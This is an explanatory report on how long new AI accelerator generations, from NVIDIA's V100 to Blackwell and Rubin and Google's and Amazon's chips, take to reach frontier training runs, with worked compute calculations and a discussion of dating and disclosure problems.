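# How long new AI chips take to reach frontier training runs

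## Accelerator generations and frontier training runs

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. The main families are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. AI companies train large models on thousands of these chips at once, adjusting each model's internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts its training data well. Makers release a faster generation every year or two, but the largest training runs keep using older chips for months or years afterwards.

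NVIDIA announced Blackwell, the successor to its Hopper generation, on 18 March 2024 and expected Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to adopt it (NVIDIA, 2024). Seventeen months later, on 20 August 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that nobody had yet done a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, NVIDIA's rack-sized system of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs. Developers were still completing their largest runs on Hopper chips and Google's TPUs. Forecasts of AI progress based on chip announcements need to allow for such a delay, because a faster chip doesn't contribute to the largest models until developers have trained one on it.

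### Peak speed and number formats

Makers rate accelerators by peak speed, the number of floating-point operations per second a chip would perform if its arithmetic circuits were never idle. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion of these per second, a petaFLOP/s is a thousand teraFLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is a thousand petaFLOP/s.

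A chip has several peak speeds, because its speed depends on how many bits each number occupies. A floating-point number uses one bit for its sign, some for an exponent that sets its rough size, and the rest for its digits. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and less data movement, so the chip can do more operations per second, but with coarser rounding. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak. Google's Ironwood TPU, for example, reaches 2,307 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 4,614 with 8-bit ones, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). 16-bit speed is the fairest basis for comparing generations, because older chips lack the shorter formats. NVIDIA added 8-bit floating point with the H100, its main Hopper chip, and 4-bit with Blackwell.

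The shorter formats also speed up training less than their peaks suggest. Patel and Nishball give results for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, on 128 H100s with December 2024 software. The chips reached 54% of their peak speed in 16-bit and 39.5% in 8-bit. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so training was about 46% faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit.

Advertised figures often include a further doubling from structured sparsity, a pattern in which two of every four entries in a matrix are zero, so that recent NVIDIA chips can skip half of the multiplications. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, which lack this pattern, so the dense peak is the relevant one. For example, NVIDIA's launch announcement rated the NVL72 rack at 1.4 exaFLOP/s, but its specifications list 1,440 petaFLOP/s for sparse 4-bit arithmetic, 720 for dense 4-bit and 360 for 16-bit. The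 16-bit figure is almost certainly for sparse arithmetic too, because it works out to 5 petaFLOP/s for each of the 72 GPUs, about twice the dense speed that Patel and Singh give for the closely related B200. The rack's dense 16-bit speed would then be 180 petaFLOP/s, an eighth of the figure in the announcement.

### The generations, their dates and their speeds

New chips can reach customers on the day they are announced or many months later. The A100 was already in full production and shipping to customers when NVIDIA (2020) announced it on 14 May 2020. NVIDIA (2017) announced the V100 on 10 May 2017. The first units went to 15 research institutions in the third quarter of that year, according to TOP500's *NVIDIA Releases First V100 GPUs Into the Wild*.

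Blackwell came out in stages. In MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), finance chief Colette Kress reported that NVIDIA shipped 13,000 sample GPUs in the quarter that ended on 27 October 2024. Production shipments were due to begin the following quarter, according to ABC News' *Nvidia beats earnings expectations as investors eye demand for Blackwell AI chips*. NVIDIA booked $11.0 billion of Blackwell revenue in that quarter, which ended on 26 January 2025. TechTarget's *Nvidia reports strong Q4, prepares for new AI GPUs* puts the release in early December 2024, more than eight months after the announcement on 18 March 2024.

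The start of the H100's mass deployment is harder to date. Patel and Nishball place January 2024 at one year after it, which implies January 2023, but they also place April 2025 at 23 months after it, which implies May 2023. Any lag measured from that start is therefore uncertain by about four months.

The table uses NVIDIA's announced speed for the V100, half of NVIDIA's published 16-bit figure for the GB200 (for the reason given above), and Patel and Singh's speeds for the other chips. "In use by" is the publication date of the first model on that chip in the research organisation Epoch AI's dataset of notable AI models. A dash marks a value missing from all of these sources.

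| Chip | Announced | First shipments or use | Dense 16-bit peak per chip (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta) | 10 May 2017 | Third quarter of 2017 | 120 |
| A100 (Ampere) | 14 May 2020 | Already shipping when announced | 312 |
| H100 (Hopper) | March 2022 | Mass deployment from January or May 2023 | about 990 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 18 March 2024 | Samples by 27 October 2024, production by 26 January 2025 | about 2,250 |
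| GB200 (Blackwell), per GPU | 18 March 2024 | As for the B200 | about 2,500 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | By February 2025 | Planned for later in 2025 | — |
| Rubin | By early 2026 | — | — |
| TPU v3 | — | In use by December 2018 | — |
| TPU v4 | — | In use by November 2021 | 275 |
| TPU v5p | — | — | 459 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | — | November 2025 | 2,307 |
| TPU, eighth generation | By 2026 | — | — |
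| Trainium2 | — | — | 667 |
| Trainium3 | — | December 2025 | — (2,520 in 8-bit) |

The B200 and the GPUs in a GB200 are versions of the same chip. The GB200 module joins two of these GPUs to one NVIDIA Grace processor. Its liquid cooling allows up to 1,200 watts per GPU, compared with 1,000 for the B200, which probably explains the difference in speed. Google has reportedly split its eighth TPU generation into one chip for training and another for running finished models. If so, only the training chip will matter for the dates of large training runs.

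### From chip speed to training compute

The amount of arithmetic in a training run, its training compute, is a product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak throughput that a training run achieves. Engineers usually report it as model FLOP utilization (MFU), which counts only the arithmetic the model itself requires. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another.

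Llama 3 405B, a language model that Meta published in 2024, shows the formula at work. Patel and Nishball give the inputs: 16,000 H100s, a utilization of 41%, 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training text. A standard rule of thumb puts the training compute of such a model at six operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and in about twice as many operations when the training software works out how to correct it. So the run needed

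6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The cluster as a whole delivered

16,000 × 990 teraFLOP/s × 0.41 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Dividing the first number by the second gives 5.6 million seconds, or about 65 days. This is a minimum, because it ignores interruptions and a later phase with much longer texts, in which utilization fell to 38%.

With the other inputs unchanged, the same number of A100s would have needed about 206 days. B200s would have been faster than H100s only if Meta could have kept them above 18% utilization. That level is low for a mature system, but a new system has to exceed it on thousands of chips at once before the switch saves time.

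### What makes a run a frontier run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. A frontier run is one that produces such a model. The paper starts with a database of 796 notable models and keeps the 276 that had a compute estimate and a publication date between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Of these, 41 were frontier models. Fine-tuned versions of a model already on the list did not count separately.

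The rule's main advantage is that its threshold rises over time. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and was one of the largest models of 2020. Four years later, Meta's small Llama 3 8B took more than twice as much, by Patel and Singh's estimate, and that was only a fiftieth of the compute of Llama 3 405B. A fixed threshold at GPT-3's level would by then have included models that any well-funded company could train. But the rule can rank only models whose compute somebody has estimated, and developers of proprietary models disclose little. Even the usual figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, around 10²⁵ FLOP, is an unconfirmed outside estimate.

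Notable models are a much wider group than frontier models. Epoch AI's dataset includes models that are highly cited or the best of their kind, whatever their size. It counts 72 notable models trained on the A100 by the end of 2023 and 85 by the spring of 2025, long after the H100 was in wide use. In ordinary training, many developers are content with a chip one or two generations old. These counts therefore measure a chip's popularity and can't show when it entered the largest runs.

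A research group that trains on a single eight-GPU server can begin as soon as the server works, but a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of identical chips, in one place or closely connected, all available for the same weeks or months. The chips must be available together because a cluster divides each training step among them. In Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 test, the 128 H100s held four copies of the model, each spread over 32 GPUs. Four GPUs shared the arithmetic of each layer, and successive groups of four handled successive layers, as on an assembly line. The copies together processed about 500,000 tokens, pooled their corrections and updated the parameters before starting the next batch.

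Every chip therefore waits for the slowest one at every step. If a developer added A100s to a cluster of H100s, the H100s would be idle much of the time unless engineers gave them more of the work. A single failed chip can hold up all the others. These problems barely exist on one server but grow with the number of chips.

The links between chips matter as much as the chips. Each of the eight GPUs in a B200 server exchanges data with the others at 900 gigabytes per second, but with GPUs outside the server at only 50, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*. The NVL72 extends the faster connection to 72 GPUs in a single liquid-cooled rack. The rack holds 18 trays of four GPUs, with nine trays of switches between them, and software can treat it as one large GPU.

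A frontier cluster consists of many such racks or servers. NVIDIA's *Form 10-K* (2025) describes systems of tens of thousands of servers that work as one computer, and calls the data centre "the new unit of computing". The first deliveries of a generation are small compared with that unit. The 13,000 Blackwell samples of autumn 2024 had, on paper, more combined 16-bit speed than the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3 405B. But NVIDIA had divided them among all its major partners, and no developer could have trained a frontier model on its share.

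## Measuring the lag between launch and use

A chip's launch can stretch over more than a year, so a figure for the lag means little without its start and end dates. NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022, and Cottier and colleagues give its release date as 21 September 2022. Mass deployment began in January or May 2023. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made its H100 machines generally available on 26 July 2023 (AWS 2023). The lag to a training run is 16 months longer measured from the announcement than from AWS's general release.

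### Starting and ending dates

The announcement is the easiest starting date to find, and it suits forecasting AI progress from chip announcements. But a lag measured from the announcement includes the time the maker needs to produce the chip, which differs greatly between generations. The A100 was already shipping when NVIDIA announced it, whereas NVIDIA's *GTC 2025* (2025) reported full production of Blackwell in March 2025, a year after its announcement.

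Once a new chip first ships, a developer can start testing its software on it, though usually with far too few chips for a frontier run. For a developer that rents its chips, the date of cloud availability may matter more, and that date varies by provider. Google Cloud offered the A100 in early July 2020, according to Fierce Sensors' *Microsoft Azure extols virtues of Nvidia A100 chips for AI work*, and AWS followed on 2 November (AWS, 2020). Microsoft announced the first A100 machines on its cloud service, Azure, in the summer of 2020, but general availability came only on 1 June 2021, the date of its *Azure announces general availability of scale-out NVIDIA A100 GPU Clusters* (2021).

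General availability also doesn't imply frontier scale. When Azure opened its GB200 machines to customers on 18 March 2025, *Accelerating the Intelligence Age with Azure AI Infrastructure* (Vegas, 2025) described a cluster of 4,000 GPUs. Its dense 16-bit peak is about 10 exaFLOP/s, compared with about 16 exaFLOP/s for the H100s that trained Llama 3 405B a year earlier. Volume deployment is closer to when a developer could assemble a frontier cluster, but it has no exact date, as the two dates for the H100 show.

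Datasets usually have one column for a chip's "release date", but the dates in it mark different events. Epoch AI dates the B200 to the day it was announced, while Cottier and colleagues date the H100 to six months after NVIDIA announced it. For the V100, they list 27 March 2018, when a version with 32 gigabytes of memory was released, six to nine months after the first V100s shipped. Comparing chip generations using such dates can show differences of half a year that developers did not cause.

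The lag can be measured to the start of the training run, its end, or the model's publication. The start date shows when a developer had a working cluster and chose to use it. The model exists by the end of the run, but outsiders may not know of it for months. Developers often disclose only the publication date, so most measured lags end there.

| From | To | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Publication | How long after a chip announcement should the public expect a frontier model trained on that chip? |
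| Announcement | End of run | How soon could such a model exist, even in secret? |
| First shipment | Start of run | How long do deliveries, construction and testing take together? |
| Cloud availability | Start of run | How long does a developer that rents its chips take? |
| Volume deployment | Start of run | How much delay remains once chips are plentiful? |

### First-use lag, hardware age and frontier lifespan

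The lag also depends on which training runs you count. A run's hardware age is the time between the launch of the chip it used and the run itself. A chip generation's first-use lag is the hardware age of the first frontier run to use it. A chip's frontier lifespan is the time from its launch to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

Suppose developers publish four frontier models trained on the same chip, 12, 20, 30 and 42 months after its launch. Measured from launch to publication, the first-use lag is 12 months, the average hardware age is 26 months and the frontier lifespan is 42 months. Quoting the lifespan as "the lag" would overstate the delay before first use by a factor of 3.5.

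The first-use lag is the right measure of how long a new chip takes to reach the frontier, though it is fragile because it rests on a single run per generation. Two published figures measure other things but are easy to mistake for it. The average run in *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 analysis, used a GPU that was 2.54 years old, and Epoch AI puts the median frontier lifespan of the V100 and newer chips at 3.9 years.

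Like counts of notable models, samples that cover a whole field mainly reflect a chip's popularity. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) tracks the GPUs that researchers report in papers at leading conferences on language processing. The V100 was the most common GPU from 2020 to 2022. The A100 passed it only in 2023 and was still the most common in 2025, five years after its launch. Papers that reported more than 32 GPUs were rare throughout the period.

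### Estimating dates that developers don't publish

Developers rarely publish when a training run began, so researchers have to estimate it. Cottier and colleagues needed two dates for each model, the day the hardware became available and the day training began, to estimate how much value the chips had lost in between. In their cost model, a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year.

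For GPUs, they assume a buyer receives the chip 90 days after it goes on the market. This gives a delivery date of 20 December 2022 for the H100, close to the earlier of the two dates for mass deployment. However, the estimate will be wrong if the release date is wrong. Epoch AI's release date for the B200 gives a delivery date of 16 June 2024, almost six months before the chip's actual release in early December.

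For TPUs, the paper uses the announcement date with no added delay. That is reasonable because Google makes TPUs for its own data centres and may be running them before it announces them. But a lag measured from assumed availability then starts at the announcement for a TPU and three months after market release for a GPU, so comparisons between Google and NVIDIA need care. The paper's table of TPU costs also gives only the release year for the TPU v2, v3 and v4.

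They date the start of training by working backwards from publication:

start of training = publication date − training time − 60 days

The 60 days allow for evaluating the model and writing up the results. If the training time is unknown, the calculation uses the median of the known times, about 33 days, which puts the start of training 93 days before publication. The cost estimate based on cloud prices uses almost the same date for when the developer obtained the chips, because it allows two months for preparation before the run and no time after it. The paper calls those two months "an educated guess".

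Cottier and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter. In one test they removed the 90-day delivery buffer and moved the default start of training 15 days closer to publication, which lowered the estimated costs by 4% on average. In another they doubled the buffer to 180 days and moved the default start 60 days earlier, which raised them by 10%. The growth rate of costs stayed the same in both tests.

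These tests provide little evidence about lags. Chips lose value slowly, so a five-month error in the start date changes their estimated value by only about an eighth, but it changes the lag by the full five months. The assumed gap between delivery and training differed by 255 days, or more than eight months, across the two tests. Comparisons of lags between chip generations are more reliable than the lags themselves, because an error shared by every chip cancels out.

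### GPT-4 as a worked example

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's hardware and training compute, so the usual claim that OpenAI trained it on A100s is an inference, though the evidence for it is good. InfoQ (December 2021) quoted Microsoft as saying that OpenAI was using its A100 machines at scale. Patel and Wong (2023) also based their cost estimates on A100s in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. The H100 did not come onto the market until September 2022, after GPT-4 had finished training.

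GPT-4's training ended in August 2022, and OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023. The start date is less certain. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts the length of the run at 90 to 100 days, which would place the start between 23 April and 2 June 2022.

OpenAI's announcement, quoted in TechPowerUp's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Claims to Outperform Humans in Certain Academic Benchmarks*, supports a date in that range. OpenAI says it trained GPT-3.5 "a year ago", so around March 2022, as a first test of a new supercomputer, then fixed some bugs before training GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore not OpenAI's first large run on that system, and its lag should not be treated as the A100's first-use lag.

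The table gives the lags in months, calculated from the dates in its headings and first column, with mid-May 2022 as the start of training.

| Starting date for the A100 | To start of training (May 2022) | To end of training (August 2022) | To publication (14 March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, already shipping (14 May 2020) | 24 | 27 | 34 |
| Delivery under the 90-day rule (12 August 2020) | 21 | 24 | 31 |
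| General availability on AWS (2 November 2020) | 18 | 21–22 | 28 |
| General availability on Azure (1 June 2021) | 11 | 14–15 | 21 |

The measured lag for one chip and one model ranges from 11 to 34 months. The Azure row is the least reliable guide to when OpenAI got access. OpenAI did use Azure, but it designed the supercomputer with Microsoft and did not have to wait for a public offering.

GPT-4 is also a useful check on the dating rules, because Cottier and colleagues knew when its training had ended. Working backwards from publication with a training time of 95 days would have put the start of training at 10 October 2022, about five months too late, and made the lag from the A100's announcement 29 months instead of 24. The default training time of 33 days would have made it 31 months. The main error is in the rules' allowance of 60 days between the end of training and publication, since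 OpenAI took between 195 and 225 days.

OpenAI's later model GPT-4.5 had a similar delay. Epoch AI estimates that the model trained on H100s from about May to September 2024, and OpenAI released it in February 2025. Both delays suggest that 60 days is too short for developers that test a model for months before release, though two models from one company don't establish a general rule.

### Missing and ambiguous records

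Many developers don't say which chips they used. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their software searched each model's description page, linked paper and code for signs of the hardware used, and a language model judged the unclear cases. For more than 40% of the models, this process found no sign of the hardware.

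The share useful for measuring lags must be smaller still, because the software accepted a mention of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, as one of its signals. CUDA runs on every NVIDIA generation, so a mention of it shows who made the chip but not whether it was a V100 or an H100.

Most of those 4,000 models are also far from the frontier. The record is more complete for frontier models, where Epoch AI identified the chip for 64 of 88. The other 24 still matter because they may include models from the companies that receive new chips first. Ríos and colleagues note that reports have linked OpenAI and Anthropic to NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, but neither company discloses which chips trained which model.

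If the first frontier run on a chip generation is secret, the measured first-use lag will be too long, and if the last one is secret, the measured frontier lifespan will be too short. Missing runs can also make the average hardware age too high or too low.

Model documentation gives training times even less often than chip names. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 openly available models against 24 disclosure criteria. Only two models met the criterion for development time, and only two met the criterion for compute used in the final training. Some of the others gave GPU-hours, but without enough detail to meet the compute criterion. Disclosure is not improving steadily either. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the later model scored lower in 11 and higher in six. Researchers will therefore probably need default values like the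 33 days for a long time.

Runs on mixed chips cause a different problem, and researchers disagree about how to handle them. Ríos and colleagues list Amazon's Nova Pro, trained on Trainium and NVIDIA chips, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, trained on Huawei Ascend and NVIDIA chips. For its lifespan study, Epoch AI counted every chip involved. *How Green Can AI Be?* (2024), a study of the environmental impact of training, leaves these models out because it is unclear how much of the work each chip did.

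Counting training runs that mix old and new chips can bias the first-use lag, and so can excluding them. Including them makes the lag look too short, because a developer that adds a few new chips to a run on old ones counts as having adopted the new generation. Excluding them removes models trained during the changeover from the sample, so the lag looks too long. Epoch AI found only four mixed frontier models, but a single model can determine a generation's first-use lag.

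OpenAI may have changed hardware partway through training GPT-4. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* attributes this claim to members of the online community around EleutherAI, a group that develops open AI models. The claim is hearsay, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's description of the run as unusually stable.

The phrase "trained on" is ambiguous even when a developer names its chip, because large language models are trained in two stages that can take place on different chips. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and in post-training, the developer adjusts its behaviour with human ratings, reinforcement learning or other methods. Epoch AI notes that developers have pretrained some models on one type of hardware and fine-tuned them on another.

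Data on pretraining and later training also get mixed up. *How Green Can AI Be?* compared reported GPU-hours with GPU-hours calculated from training compute, and found fine-tuned models for which the reported hours covered the fine-tuning while the compute was that of the original model. Similarly, the August 2022 end date for GPT-4's training is almost certainly the end of pretraining, and some training continued after it, since OpenAI spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model before its release.

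Training stages can differ greatly in size. For OpenAI's o-series, the reasoning models it began to release in 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. A developer that pretrained a model on H100s and did only this later training on Blackwell could truthfully say it had trained the model on Blackwell, although those chips had supplied less than a quarter of the total compute. Such a model should count as a frontier run on Blackwell only if the Blackwell stage alone would rank among the ten largest runs.

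## First frontier runs on each generation, from the V100 to Blackwell

There seems to be no published series of first-use lags, so it has to be built model by model. The table below measures each NVIDIA generation's lag from its first shipments, or from market release for the H100. For Blackwell, the starting date is early December 2024, when production chips came out, one to four months after customers received samples.

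For each NVIDIA generation, the table lists the earliest known frontier-size run, the first run to set a compute record, and other runs that might qualify as either. The author calculated all lags, in months to the model's publication. The model dates and chip counts in the V100, A100, H100 and TPU rows are commonly cited figures that still need checking against the developers' documents, except for GPT-4's release date and Llama's chip count.

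| Generation and first shipment | Model | Published | Chips | Lag from first shipment | Lag from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, third quarter of 2017 | Turing-NLG (earliest known large language model on the chip) | 13 February 2020 | 256 | 28–31 | 33 |
| V100 | GPT-3 (record for a language model) | 28 May 2020 | Undisclosed | 32–35 | 37 |
| A100, 14 May 2020 | Megatron-Turing NLG (earliest known frontier run, and a record) | 11 October 2021 | 2,240–3,360 | 17 | 17 |
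| A100 | GPT-4 (later record) | 14 March 2023 | Undisclosed | 34 | 34 |
| H100, 21 September 2022 | Inflection-2 (earliest known frontier run) | 22 November 2023 | 5,000 | 14 | 20 |
| H100 | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 16,000 | 22 | 28 |
| H100 | Grok 3 (first clear record) | 17 February 2025 | 100,000 or more | 29 | 35 |
| Blackwell, early December 2024 | GPT-5.2 (Hopper and GB200) | December 2025 | Undisclosed | 12 | 21 |
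| Blackwell | GPT-5.3-Codex | Early February 2026 | Undisclosed | 14 | 23 |
| Blackwell | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Undisclosed | 17 | 25 |
| Blackwell | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's largest run) | 3 September 2026 | More than 100,000 | 21 | 30 |
| TPU v4, announced 18 May 2021 | PaLM (record) | 4 April 2022 | 6,144 | — | 11 |
| Trillium (TPU v6e), announced 14 May 2024 | Gemini 2.0 (size undisclosed) | 11 December 2024 | Undisclosed | — | 7 |

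### V100, A100 and H100

Any of these rows may be missing an earlier frontier run, but that run should not predate the first notable model trained on the chip, because frontier models are nearly always notable enough for Epoch AI's dataset. The first notable models appeared around 30 January 2018 for the V100, 20 April 2021 for the A100 and 22 November 2023 for the H100. These dates include only models whose hardware is known, so a secret run could still be earlier.

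For the H100, the two dates coincide. On 22 November 2023, the start-up Inflection AI announced Inflection-2, which it had trained on 5,000 H100s using about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is close to the usual estimate for GPT-4, so the run was clearly frontier-scale. The H100's 14-month first-use lag is therefore the most certain in the table.

The A100's first-use lag is between 11 and 17 months. Microsoft and NVIDIA published Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, less than six months after the first notable A100 model. They trained it on 270 billion tokens, which took an estimated 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP (six operations per parameter per token), nearly three times as much as GPT-3. The chip count in the table is a range because they published timings for several cluster sizes on a machine with 4,480 A100s.

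The V100's row is the weakest because it is unclear which run was the chip's first at the frontier. The row uses Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and was the largest language model at the time by parameter count. But NVIDIA had trained its own Megatron models on 512 V100s in 2019, and one of them may have used enough compute to count as a frontier model. If so, the lag falls to roughly two years. Google was also training many of the largest models of 2018 and 2019 on TPUs, so the V100's late start at the frontier doesn't mean that the chip was hard to get or use.

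GPT-3's record is uncertain too. The model used far more compute than any earlier language model, but some estimates for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, are about as high.

The H100's first frontier run came well before its first training-compute record. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on H100s, needed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the roughly 5 × 10²⁵ in outside estimates for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, published seven months earlier. The first clear record on H100s came in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also trained on H100s, followed ten days later.

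By then the H100 had been in frontier use for 15 months, and the largest known training runs on it had grown from 5,000 chips to at least 100,000. The A100's first known frontier run, Megatron-Turing NLG, set a record without such a build-up, because a few thousand new chips were enough in 2021.

### Blackwell

The first frontier run on Blackwell is harder to identify than the first on the H100 because OpenAI and NVIDIA disclosed the hardware of four successive models in different ways.

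GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. NVIDIA describes it as "trained and deployed" on infrastructure that included Hopper and GB200 NVL72 systems, which doesn't establish how much of the training ran on Blackwell. OpenAI could have pretrained the model on Hopper and used the newer racks only for later training, or only to run the finished model. The 12-month lag is therefore a lower limit.

NVIDIA is more definite about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, saying that all of its training ran on GB200 NVL72 racks. But NVIDIA also describes the model as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning of GPT-5.2. If OpenAI started from the parameters of one of those models, NVIDIA's statement may cover only the additional training. Neither company has given a chip count, so the run's size is unknown.

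GPT-5.5 is a stronger candidate. OpenAI released it on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Six days later, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called it its "latest and smartest model yet" and said it was trained in Abilene, Texas. The Abilene site, the flagship of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme, runs GB200 systems. The run was probably of frontier size, but OpenAI did not publish its compute or GPU count.

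Patel and Nishball reported on 20 August 2025 that nobody had yet done a large training run on Blackwell GB200 NVL72 racks, and GPT-5.5 had been released by 23 April 2026. If training GPT-5.5 counts as a frontier run, the first such run on these racks ended between 8 and 17 months after production shipments began.

GPT-6 Astra is the first Blackwell model with enough published detail to establish the size of its training run. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions advances in pretraining and reinforcement learning but doesn't specify the hardware. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it its largest training run ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it "the first run that we've trained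 on more than 100,000 GPUs."

It's unclear from those statements which stage of training used the GPUs, and Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details. But at a briefing before the launch, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said the company had used the 100,000 GPUs for pretraining, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex therefore doesn't apply to Astra.

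NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, named the chip generation in a post on X. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes the post, which gives the hardware as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". The number presumably refers to GPUs, and 100,000 of them would fill about 1,400 racks. It can't refer to racks, as the article assumes, because 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, which at up to 1,200 watts each could draw 8.6 gigawatts. OpenAI's original goal for all of its US sites together was 10 gigawatts by 2029.

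"Grace Blackwell" covers both the GB200 and the newer GB300, so Huang's post doesn't show which version OpenAI used. If the site was Abilene, the GB200 is more likely.

Astra was a frontier run on any reasonable assumptions. If its GPUs were GB200s, 100,000 of them would have a dense 16-bit peak of about 250 exaFLOP/s, roughly 16 times that of Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B. Even at 20% utilization for only 30 days, they would have performed 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than three times as many as Llama's training took. It is unknown whether Astra also set a record across all developers, because the others don't publish comparable figures.

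Astra's training may have begun well before its release. *GPT 6*, a web page that tracks OpenAI's models, quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying on 12 March 2026 that OpenAI was "training right now" in Abilene a model he hoped would be the world's best. The page identifies the model as GPT-6. If so, OpenAI was already training Astra 15 months after the first production shipments, almost six months before publication. But GPT-5.5 also came from Abilene and appeared six weeks after Altman spoke, so he may have meant that model.

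Safety testing, rather than hardware, caused part of the delay before release. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release to add tests after finding that Astra's hacking abilities might reach the "critical" level in the company's safety rules.

The lags are shorter when measured from delivery to the site. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle*, from July 2025, reports that the first GB200 racks arrived in Abilene in June. GPT-5.5 followed about 10 months after that delivery, and Astra about 15 months after it.

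NVIDIA names Cohere, Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab among the other companies training on Blackwell, but it doesn't give the size of any run, so the evidence doesn't establish an earlier frontier run.

Meta's Muse Spark Open is better documented. NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta’s Muse Spark Open* (2026) lists the GB300 NVL72 as its training hardware but gives no chip count. The model is a mixture-of-experts, so each token passes through only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters, and training compute depends on the smaller number. To match the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta would have needed about 143 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as it used for Llama. Muse Spark Open is therefore evidence that Meta trains on GB300s, but probably not that it has done a frontier run on them.

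### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google's best-documented case is PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens with 6,144 TPU v4 chips, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times the compute of Megatron-Turing NLG. PaLM appeared 11 months after Google announced the TPU v4, while Megatron-Turing NLG appeared 17 months after Nvidia announced the A100. But Google can install its own chips before announcing them, so some of that six-month difference may only come from counting from the announcement.

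For later Google models, either the size of the training run or the chip generation is missing. Google said it trained Gemini 2.0 entirely on Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU. The model came out seven months after the chip was announced, which would be the shortest lag in the table, but Google didn't publish the model's training compute. The first version released, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was a smaller, faster model whose training may not have been a frontier run.

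Google's documentation for Gemini 3, released in November 2025, lists TPUs as the training hardware but doesn't specify their generation. Gemini 4 and xAI's 2026 Grok models also can't be added to the table until their chip generations are identified.

Anthropic's Claude models can't be placed in it either, because the company doesn't disclose which of its NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips trained which model. In October 2025 Amazon opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. It could support a frontier run, but its opening date doesn't establish when one began or which model it produced.

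### Rubin in December 2026

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has reached customers, but no developer appears to have disclosed a frontier run on it. In July 2026, Roach reported seeing a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack running OpenAI workloads in NVIDIA's laboratory (*Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, 2026). Later that month, SiliconANGLE reported that a second AI developer, Safe Superintelligence, was getting access to the platform (*Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026).

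NVIDIA announced with its financial results on 17 November that it had increased production of Vera Rubin NVL72 racks and begun shipping them. It called this the fastest product ramp in its history, according to *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, a brief from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. Racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius.

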